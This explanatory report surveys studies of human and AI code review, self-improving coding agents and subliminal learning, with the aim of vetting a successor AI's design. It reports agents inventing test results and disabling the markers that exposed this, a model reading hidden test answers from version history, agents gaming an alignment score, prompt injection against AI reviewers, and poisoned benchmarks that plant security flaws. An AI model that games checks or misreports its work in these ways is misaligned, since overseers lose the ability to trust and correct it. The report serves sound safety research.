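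In real projects, nobody knows how many flaws there are. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, a 2021 study, examines Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must review every change. The researchers searched 404,878 reviews and identified 516 in which somebody had caught a security defect. In the project's bug records, they found 239 security defects that had got through review. These counts can't show what share of defects reviewers miss, because the researchers assembled the two groups separately in order to compare them. Their keyword search may have missed some of the defects that reviewers caught, and the bug records contain only the escaped defects that somebody later noticed.

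Other studies of real projects have produced conflicting results on how much review helps. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite several studies in which additional reviews and reviewers were associated with more secure software, and a study of the Chromium project that contradicted those findings.

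### From these experiments to a successor's design

Most of the flaws in these studies were mistakes. The researchers who planted flaws based them on standard descriptions of common vulnerabilities and made no special effort to hide them. At first, 79% of reviewers missed the unfamiliar flaw and only 35% missed the textbook one, so a saboteur who knew this would choose an unfamiliar flaw. However, none of these studies measured how often reviewers miss sabotage.

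People also wrote the code in these experiments. Experienced reviewers know the mistakes people tend to make, such as starting a count at one instead of zero, and look for them without being asked. They have had less practice with an AI's mistakes, which may turn up where a human author would rarely go wrong.

The programs were also ordinary software, and in the holiday experiment, the 140 or so lines on the screen contained everything a reviewer needed to find the flaw. A reviewer can learn much less about a successor's behaviour from its code, as with the penalty for questions. A code reviewer's success rate is therefore reasonable evidence about the harness and some evidence about the training program, but almost none about the trained model.

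Some differences favour the engineer. The volunteers in both online experiments worked alone, for a five-dollar donation to charity, on code they had never seen. A company reviewing its next model can use specialists, give them several days, and let them run the code.

### Three reviewers and twenty generations

A company can also use several reviewers, which looks very effective on simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that three people review each design, each finds half of all flaws, and whether one person finds a flaw has no bearing on whether the others do. A flaw then gets past one reviewer half the time, past two a quarter of the time, and past all three an eighth of the time, or 12.5%. One half is a plausible guess for ordinary bugs, since 76 of the 146 participants in the holiday experiment found the one the researchers planted beside the security flaw.

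Now suppose that a fifth of flaws are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because none of the three has the knowledge to notice them. Each reviewer still finds half of all flaws, so each must find 62.5% of the visible ones. All three miss a visible flaw with probability 0.375 × 0.375 × 0.375, or about 5%. Out of 100 flaws, they miss about 4 of the 80 visible ones and all 20 of the invisible ones, or about 24% in total.

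Each round of self-improvement repeats the risk that reviewers miss a flaw. Suppose that 5% of designs contain one serious flaw and that the company builds 20 successors. If reviewers miss 12.5% of flaws, the chance that a given generation has a flaw that survives review is 0.05 × 0.125, or about 0.6%. The chance that this happens at least once in 20 generations is 1 − (1 − 0.00625)^20, or about 12%. If reviewers miss 24% of flaws, the chance over 20 generations is about 21%.

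| Reviewers | Flaws missed, independent reviewers | At least one survives 20 generations | Flaws missed, a fifth invisible | At least one survives 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12% | 24% | 22% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 20% | 18% |

Doubling the number of reviewers from three to six nearly removes the risk if they are independent, but barely changes it if they share a blind spot. We can't tell these cases apart from the online experiments, because they measured reviewers one at a time. A company that knows its average reviewer finds half of all flaws can't tell how much it would gain from hiring more unless it also knows whether its reviewers miss the same flaws.

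They may do so even when no flaw is invisible, because some flaws are harder to find than others. In the first review of the holiday program, participants missed the SQL injection 35% of the time and the negative number 79% of the time. If the two flaws were equally common, the average miss rate would be 57%, and cubing that gives an estimate that three reviewers would all miss about 18% of flaws. But three participants picked at random would all miss the SQL injection about 4% of the time and the negative number about 49% of the time. The average of those two rates is 27%, about one and a half times the 18% estimate.

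*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large* tested the effect of extra reviewers. Each inspection team had one, two or four people, randomly assigned from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and either one or two teams inspected each piece of code. After observing 88 inspections, the researchers concluded that the results challenged some long-held beliefs about the most cost-effective way to inspect code. A company reviewing a successor design would do better to choose reviewers with different knowledge than to add more people with the same training. An AI reviewer would be most useful if it found flaws that people overlook.

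The calculation for 20 generations also assumes that each design has the same 5% chance of a flaw, regardless of earlier flaws. This might be too pessimistic if the company learns from each flaw it discovers and looks for similar ones in later designs. It might also be much too optimistic, because each successor may help design the next. If reviewers miss a tendency in the fourth generation to plant flaws where they seldom look, the fifth design's chance of a flaw is above 5%, and the reviewers' record on the first four designs is a poor guide to whether they will find it.

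## Experiments on reviewers who are helped or replaced by AI

The engineer could give the design to a second AI and ask what is wrong with it. Checking a complaint about one line is much easier than searching 2,000 lines for flaws, so she might confirm flaws she would never have found herself. The benefit depends on whether the AI points out the flaws that matter, and on how she reviews the rest of the design once she has its list.

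### The first AI critics

OpenAI first tested the idea on summaries of stories and articles. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models on human-written critiques. In a typical example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The gain was just as large for flaws that someone had put into a summary to mislead readers.

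Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect whether a summary had a flaw with how well it could state the flaw. Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws and stating them was shrinking. A model may therefore detect that a design is bad without being able to show the engineer why.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code instead of summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into short programs that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI then trained a critic called CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. For comparison,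 contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed programs themselves. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each and could run the code.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Even on an especially hard tenth of the programs, where a separate model trained to recognise tampering was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. But they reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone, but more than people alone.

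The contractors in these teams mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own. This filtering is useful, but if the engineer works the same way, they will probably miss any flaw that the AI misses.

One result in the paper's appendix is closer to her situation. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem without running any code. The AI's critiques did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had generated a great many solutions to find such difficult pairs, while the critic spent far less computing time looking for the bug. A tool AI that searches through thousands of designs before displaying one would put a critic at the same disadvantage.

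### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

CriticGPT reviewed one short program at a time, but the AI reviewer OpenAI now runs on every proposed change to its own code can search the whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that this access helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. By OpenAI's own count, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

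That percentage is good evidence of whether the comments are worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewer misses. OpenAI did test the reviewer's recall, the share of known flaws it finds, on problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with little computing time. Like Fagan's error counts, this test left out any flaw that nobody had noticed.

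The company deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. It wants comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an ordinary bug wastes 60 minutes if nobody catches it, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves an average of 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes. One with a 10% chance loses an average of 8.5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. But suppose the comment concerns a line that lets a successor act without permission, and missing that line would lose 1,000 hours. Then even a comment with a 1% chance of being right saves an average of nearly 10 hours. The engineer should therefore ask for many more doubtful comments than a developer would want for ordinary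 work. OpenAI's reviewer accepts such instructions.

Anthropic's code review system uses several agents at once, some of which look for bugs. It then tries to verify each finding and ranks the bugs by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, and people still decide whether to approve the change.

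Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The actual rate of false alarms could be higher, because this count leaves out wrong findings that engineers accept or ignore without marking. Anthropic, which sells the system, gives no figure for recall.

Evidence from public projects is less favorable to AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of comments from people and between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers. In the paper's own sample, projects accepted 45% of the changes that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The second comparison is hard to interpret, because a good reviewer sometimes blocks a bad change, and maintainers may not read changes they don't want, leaving those with only an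 AI review.

### Benchmarks built from real bugs

Researchers can measure recall independently by taking bugs that developers have already fixed, going back to the change that introduced each one, and checking whether an AI reviewer flags the bug. The results depend heavily on the model and the code.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the software company Nutanix, tested AI code reviewers on 174 bugs from open-source Python projects. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some other way. A team that judged this tool by the quality of its comments would badly underestimate how many bugs it misses.

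*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures with newer models. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, tested agents on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. The agents could explore each project but were not told whether the change they were reviewing contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 listed the known bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier.

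Half of these bugs were not reported until after the project had accepted the change, and Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of that half. This is the best evidence here that an AI can help human reviewers notice more. Public projects publish their fixes, so a model might have seen some of them in training. To check for this, Yang and colleagues used another 800 tasks from a large company's private code. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs could not be recognised without knowing the rest of the project. Newer models again did better than older ones. Like the private code, the design of a successor is new, and much of what makes it safe or unsafe lies outside the lines under review.

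Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested whether AI reviewers raise the same concerns as people. They turned human review comments into tests, let a coding agent revise the program using only the AI's comments, and ran the tests on the result. Four AI reviewers together covered only about 40% of the human concerns, but they often made useful comments about other aspects of the code. A company would therefore miss many useful comments if it replaced its human reviewers with these tools or refused to use the tools at all.

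### What people do with the AI's list

The engineer would benefit most if she used the AI's comments to supplement her own search. But Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found that developers tend to use such comments as a guide to where to look.

The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and recorded 29 developers doing 72 code reviews. The developers worked alone in some reviews and started from ChatGPT's comments in others. In a third condition, they received a list of every planted problem and believed that an AI had written it.

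Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had reported. Those who worked alone commented on many different parts of the programs, while those given a list of problems concentrated on the places it mentioned. Developers who had ChatGPT's help reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they were no more confident in their reviews.

They also did not save time. Even with the perfect list, they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a review bot in industry, likewise found no conclusive evidence of time savings, and human reviewers did not write significantly fewer comments.

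ChatGPT was then a much weaker reviewer than the systems of 2026, so the result for serious problems may be out of date. The effect on attention could well grow as the lists improve, because a developer who has found the last 50 comments correct has less reason to look elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for this reason, and worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. The engineer could read the design and write down her concerns before opening the AI's list, but Tufano and colleagues did not test that order.

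### The argument for ending human review

Most of these researchers want AI to assist human reviewers, but Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes.

He thinks agents can already do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing standards and explaining the code to the team. He also thinks that having people review AI-written code gives false comfort. A person faced with hundreds of plausible lines approves them because they look right and the tests pass. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and the queue grows as agents write faster. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

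Monperrus presents no new experiment. His main evidence of AI agents' ability is that the best ones resolve more than 70% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and requests from Python projects. But somebody has already reported those problems, whereas a reviewer has to find them. Pereira and colleagues built their benchmark from the same collection, and their best systems found only a third of the bugs, though the two rates are not directly comparable. The newer models tested by Yang's team make Monperrus's case look stronger, but they still missed more than a quarter of the known bugs.

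His proposal would also leave the engineer with much of her job, because he reserves high-risk changes and new architectures for human approval. But it is hard to decide which changes qualify. Design C's rule about silence was one line in a long configuration file, and a company could easily classify an edit to that file as routine.

### Shared blind spots

Monperrus lists several objections to his own argument. One is that a reviewing model may overlook exactly the flaws that an authoring model from the same family tends to produce, which resembles the reply to Leike about copies of one model making the same mistakes. If the tool AI proposes a penalty for questions because it overlooked the deleted database, another copy may overlook it too.

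This arrangement is already common. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 code changes on GitHub that AI products had written and then reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them (84%), though people may also have reviewed many of these changes.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes and 53% of those on human-written ones, which Trębacz and colleagues take as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But these rates don't account for problems the reviewer missed. In their recall test, it found a smaller share of the known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code. This could be because the writer and reviewer share a blind spot, or because AI-written code is harder for anyone to review.

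A test with two models could separate these explanations. Each model would write some programs and then review both sets. If each missed more flaws in its own programs than the other model did, the cause would probably be a shared blind spot. If both did worse on the same set, that set would be harder.

The figures from Yang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between an AI's blind spots and people's:

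| Known bugs | Claude Opus 5 found | Claude Opus 5 missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 that people caught before accepting the change | 398 | 102 |
| 500 that people reported only afterwards | 321 | 179 |

If the AI's misses were unrelated to people's, it would have missed about 140 bugs in each row. It missed 179 of the bugs that people had missed, so some bugs seem to be hard for both. The overlap is only partial, which helps a company that uses both. However, the researchers collected the two groups of bugs differently, which may explain part of the gap.

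### Misleading the reviewer, and approval without doubt

Another objection is that an attacker can tell the reviewing model to ignore a flaw or approve the change by putting instructions in a comment, a name or other text in the code. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this and that human reviewers do not have the same weakness.

AI reviewers can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Yang and colleagues found cases in which agents missed a bug because they believed a misleading description of the change or a misleading comment in the code. A comment beside design C's rule might read "default agreed with the operations team", and an AI reviewer could accept it without looking for any such agreement. A person might accept it too, but she could phone the operations team to check. The engineer could also remove the comments and explanations before giving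 the AI the code, but the AI would then lose helpful information as well as misleading information.

The remaining danger is an approval that hides uncertainty. Monperrus writes that a person who doesn't understand a change will usually admit it, whereas a model may simply approve it. An empty list of findings looks the same whether the model checked the reward function carefully or failed to understand it. He suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, and training reviewers to abstain when unsure and to give confidence estimates that match their record. For ordinary bugs, a company can check that record within months by counting how many changes approved with 95% confidence later turned out to be faulty, but this count would miss an inactive backdoor.

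## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves or other models

Most of the code in the review experiments was ordinary software. Since 2025, researchers have also run systems that rewrite parts of themselves, so people can compare each proposed improvement with what the improved system did. These systems install and test their own changes, which makes them agents. An engineer with a tool AI would install the changes herself, so she can learn from these experiments only how good such designs tend to be and what it takes to find their flaws.

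### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system rewrites only the harness, never the model's weights. Each round works like this:

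1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few children have the best chance, but it can pick any of them.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. The system tries the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

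After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems the researchers used from SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a company that rejected every change that lowered the score would have discarded those ancestors and the line that led to the best agent.

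Some of the improvements are easy to follow. The first agent could edit a file only by rewriting the whole file. A later one could replace a single passage, and the edit failed if the passage was missing or appeared more than once. The improvements also carried over to a newer model and a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score.

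### An honesty check that an agent disabled

When the record of a task grew long, Claude sometimes typed out a command together with an invented result, a fault the researchers hoped the system could fix. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, explains that such a log then became part of the model's input, so the model went on to treat its code as tested.

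The researchers made the harness write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a separate program looked for them. An agent could earn up to one point for not inventing results. Once it had stopped inventing them, it could earn up to one more for using its tools.

One agent reached 1.67 points by legitimate means over 150 rounds, while another reached the maximum of 2 after two changes. The second agent's last change stopped the harness from writing the markers to the log, although its instructions were to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent results.

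The new code's comment, "Use structured format instead of text markers", was accurate, and a reviewer who judged the code only as programming might have preferred it to the old version. To see the harm, she had to know what the markers were for, and the program that depended on them was elsewhere. Sakana AI says that the system's traceable history of changes let the team catch the problem quickly. But the people reading that history had designed the markers, and the change was only a few lines long. This is one success under good conditions, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would miss such a change.

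Nobody can tell from the code whether the model made the change to raise its score or to tidy the log. The loop would have rewarded the change either way, as it rewarded the line about silence in design C. The agents could not see the detecting program when they made their changes, and Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more common when agents could see it. The engineer must similarly choose whether to tell a tool AI which checks she will run on its design. If she does, the tool may produce a design that passes the checks without fixing the problem.

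### Learning a flaw from a benchmark

An agent can also pick up a flaw by doing what its benchmark rewards. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) applied Thompson's question about compilers to coding agents that write their own next versions. They gave three such systems a contaminated benchmark whose exercises a program could pass only by skipping a standard security check that confirms a website's identity. Programmers sometimes have good reason to skip this check on internal test machines, but skipping it on the public internet lets an attacker pose as the website.

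Roesner and Kohno then ran the evolved agents three times on each of 10 ordinary tasks that gave them no reason to skip the check. Agents that evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never skipped it, but many that evolved on the contaminated version skipped it every time. The researchers let one contaminated agent from each system continue to evolve on other benchmarks, then counted how many of its 30 programs were still unsafe.

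| System and model | Before further evolution | After a clean benchmark | After a general security benchmark | After exercises designed to undo this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine with altered instructions, Qwen3.5 | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Ordinary tests missed the flaw because a program that skips the check still fetches the right page. In larger tasks, such as installing a software package, the agents did the job properly but usually skipped the check. The general security benchmark included a task about this flaw, but it was worded differently from the other tasks, and the agent often passed it but still skipped the check elsewhere. The results in the last column look much better, but the people who designed those exercises already knew what the flaw was.

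The attack did not work on the unaltered Darwin Gödel Machine, which is instructed to make general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno had to change those instructions before the attack worked, and they think this protection was accidental. Even with the changed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not adopt the flaw in that system, though it did in the other two. The engineer could also ask a tool AI for general improvements without extra effort, but the experiment varied models and systems together, so we can't tell from it how much that request alone would help.

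In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, three AI reviewers examine each proposed change. When the system ran on Qwen3.5, all three supported skipping the check in every case, and their objections were about complexity and testing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent proposing changes called its own rule a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The reviewers asked for simpler wording, and the rule stayed.

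Roesner and Kohno added a fourth AI reviewer, with instructions to veto anything that raised a security problem. In the first round it approved the change, on the grounds that the rule applied only to test environments and that a strict check would make the agent fail there. Half of the agent's programs were then unsafe. In the next round it required the agent to try a secure connection first, and all the programs were safe. This was a single run, but it shows that the pressure to score well can affect even a reviewer whose only job is security. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving such a reviewer a veto that applies regardless of the score.

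They did not test human reviewers, but they cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited supervision by simulated humans substantially reduced the loss of safety as agents evolved. They also expect conventional code review to find this flaw easily, because it appears in plain text in the evolved agents.

One of the evolved instructions gives some reason to doubt that human review is enough. It told the agent to skip the certificate check for servers with self-signed certificates, which internal test servers often use. The exception seems sensible, and a reviewer might well accept it. But the model also applied it to public websites, which the reviewer could have discovered only by running the agent on ordinary tasks.

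The researchers also found a flaw unrelated to their attack. In records of early runs with Hyperagents, they saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 recover the hidden tests and reference solutions from the project's version history. The code of the Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak. The developers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. The leak does not necessarily undermine the reported gains, because the older models in the published experiments may never have used it, but it gave a stronger model a way to cheat.

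### Comparing the new program with the old one

An engineer who still has the old version can run both and look for cases where the new one does worse. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 30 programs that AI systems had evolved from human-written ones, using an approach like that of Google's AlphaEvolve.

One program decides which graphics chip should run which AI model. The human version has 45 lines and puts each model on the least loaded chip. Two evolved versions beat it on the benchmark. One has 456 lines and tries many arrangements, then improves each by moving and swapping models. The other has 66 lines and compares every chip with every other chip before each placement. With ten times as many chips, the human version takes about ten times as long and the 66-line version about a hundred times. The researchers read the code first and suspected that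 both evolved versions would be slow on large systems and might do worse on unfamiliar workloads. Measurements confirmed both suspicions.

Zhou and colleagues then built a tool, AIchilles, to search for such cases automatically. It runs both programs on the same valid input and records a weakness if the new one crashes where the old one succeeds, uses much more time or memory, or gives a worse answer. It uses a separate AI agent to look for each kind of weakness, because a single agent that had found one crash tended to look for similar crashes. The agents only suggest inputs, and AIchilles runs the programs to determine whether those inputs reveal a weakness.

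The search found 49 distinct weaknesses, of which 25 involved running time, 11 memory, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 worse answers. Other methods, including random inputs, found fewer weaknesses in the same six hours and none involving worse answers.

One crash came from a program that distributes copies of a neural network's components, so that busy components can share their work. The human version adds one copy at a time, always for the component with the most work per copy. The evolved version ranks the components once and hands out up to 20 copies from that list. With 8 components and 288 copies to place, the list had only 8 entries, and the program crashed when it tried to read a ninth. This version had scored well on its benchmark despite the bug, which a careful reader might have caught by asking what happens when the list is shorter than 20.

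Warning the AI about all four kinds of weakness did not prevent them. Zhou and colleagues had more success when they ran their search on every candidate and heavily penalised any that showed a weakness. The search could find no weaknesses in the winning programs. But the gain over the human program fell from 19% to nothing for placing models on chips, and from 49% to 3.9% for scheduling database transactions. The score for the program that distributes copies rose a little. These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the same search guided the selection and judged the winners. A different search might still find weaknesses in them.

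Zhou and colleagues also propose making each change small, perhaps one condition or one helper function, and testing it before making the next. This would slow the search for improvements but make each one easier to explain and undo. Their experiment supports the testing, but it did not limit the size of changes, so it can't show whether smaller ones would be safer. The comparison between evolution systems weakly suggests they would be. Programs from Engram had fewer weaknesses than those from the other two, and its transaction scheduler stayed closer to the human code, although Engram also produced the 456-line program.

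The comparison is most useful when the old and new programs do the same job and somebody can say which result is better. It would work well for the faster matrix multiplication. To test the penalty on questions, the engineer could give the old and new assistants the same requests, but she would have to judge for herself whether a question the new one left out was worth asking.

### Checks that stay silent

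A design may also include its own alarms, and *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested how well these work. AI agents wrote programs for two arcade games, a survival game, a simulated online service and a daily report compiled from other applications, then improved the programs over several rounds. Some agents also had to write down the assumptions behind their rules and add checks for them.

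The researchers then froze each program and changed something in its surroundings, such as how objects move or how long information takes to arrive. AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote nearly all the changes. A program counted as failing if its score fell by more than half. The figures below are for programs written by OpenAI's Codex. The simple alarm in the last column goes off when successes fall below half their usual number.

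| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| Daily report | 28 | 89% | could not be used |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. After one of the changes, the divers swam away from the submarine, so it never reached any. The check had nothing to test, so there was no alarm when rescues fell to zero.

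A reviewer could read that check line by line and find nothing wrong with it. To find the flaw, she would have to ask what happens if the submarine never reaches a diver. The simple alarm avoids this problem because it monitors the result. But it works only if the program can detect the result, and the program that wrote the daily report had no way to check whether the report was correct.

Codex could usually fix the failures that its checks had missed. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 missed failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in the daily report. Calling Codex earlier would have helped more than improving its repairs. In a ten-day replay, failing Seaquest programs delivered 35% of their normal performance if nobody called the agent, and 46% if their own checks called it. A perfect repairer in place of Codex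 added only one percentage point, while replacing the checks with a monitor built from records of normal runs raised the figure to 81%, though that monitor also reacted to many harmless changes.

Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph telling Codex that only a broken check would call it back. In new programs, the share of failures it missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the daily report. The researchers had predicted in writing that the problem would persist. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed between 84% and 100% of failures in the daily report. When the researchers asked Codex for broader checks, telling it to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every failure but also raised alarms in 99.8% of normal Seaquest games.

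The exact miss rates are uncertain because five changes account for 187 of the 295 failures in the wider Seaquest experiment. The plausible range for the 52% in the table is 32% to 71%. Even at 32%, the fact that a successor's own alarms haven't gone off would not give the engineer good evidence that it is working.

### Research by AI, judged by people

A tool AI might also suggest a new training method, which is harder to judge than a change to a program. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

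The score in this experiment is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, while the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained only on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five. The agents also found ways to game the score, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary for the OECD's incident monitor. The experiment had the clear measure of success that Carlsmith looks for, but people still had to find out how the agents had obtained their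 score.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader experiment in which Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including flattery and reward hacking. Its methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. They outscored proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Anthropic advises against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Claude submitted more than 150 attempts at reducing deception alone.

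Testing so many methods can make the best one look better than it is. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and chance typically shifts a measured score by 3 points in either direction. The highest score would then be about 8 points too high by luck alone. To check for this, the researchers tested the best method again under different conditions. It still worked in a separate audit of the model's behaviour and on a model 4.5 times as large. An engineer who receives one recommended method from a tool AI should ask how many others it tried and whether anyone has retested the recommended one.

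Experts were much less impressed when they judged the research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Two results are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a problem. Still, these researchers knew the questions better than most outside reviewers would.

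### How people found the flaws

The flaws in these experiments came to light in different ways, usually after a score had suggested that all was well.

| Flaw | How people found it |
|---|---|
| An agent stops writing the markers that expose invented results | Reading the history of changes |
| A program for placing models on chips becomes very slow on large systems | Reading, then measuring on new workloads |
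| A program crashes when its list is too short | Searching for inputs on which it does worse than the old version |
| An agent skips the security check on public websites | Giving it new tasks and inspecting the programs it wrote |
| A program's alarms stay silent when it fails | Changing its surroundings on purpose |
| An agent can look up the answers to its test | By chance, in the records of early runs |

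Reading code worked best when the reader knew what it was for or could tell from its structure that it would be slow. New tests exposed more of the flaws, but only after someone had thought of a way the program might fail. The engineer could read a tool AI's design for a harness in the same way, and build a copy to test.

She would have more trouble catching the two flaws that people found in records of how a system had developed and behaved, because a tool AI might give her only the final version of its design. If that version lacked the marker-writing code and she had no earlier version to compare it with, she would have much less reason to notice the omission. She can ask the tool for its earlier versions and any trial results, but she would then have to consider whether that record is complete.

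## Experiments on training data and trained models, which cannot be read like code

Even if the engineer has read the whole training program and found nothing wrong, she has not yet examined the data or the weights, which largely determine how the successor behaves. In one recent experiment, researchers ran the same training program on two sets of random-looking numbers. Asked to name a favourite politician, one of the resulting models mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers and the other in about 78%.

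### Traits that pass through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
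2. They ask the teacher to continue 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a student on these numbers, which means giving an already trained model some further training. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher, and never sees the instruction about the animal.
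5. They train a second student in the same way on numbers from a model with no such instruction, then ask both students for their favourite animal.

The first student often picks up the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues found that a student could also pick up misaligned behaviour, and that traits could pass through code and written reasoning as well as through numbers.

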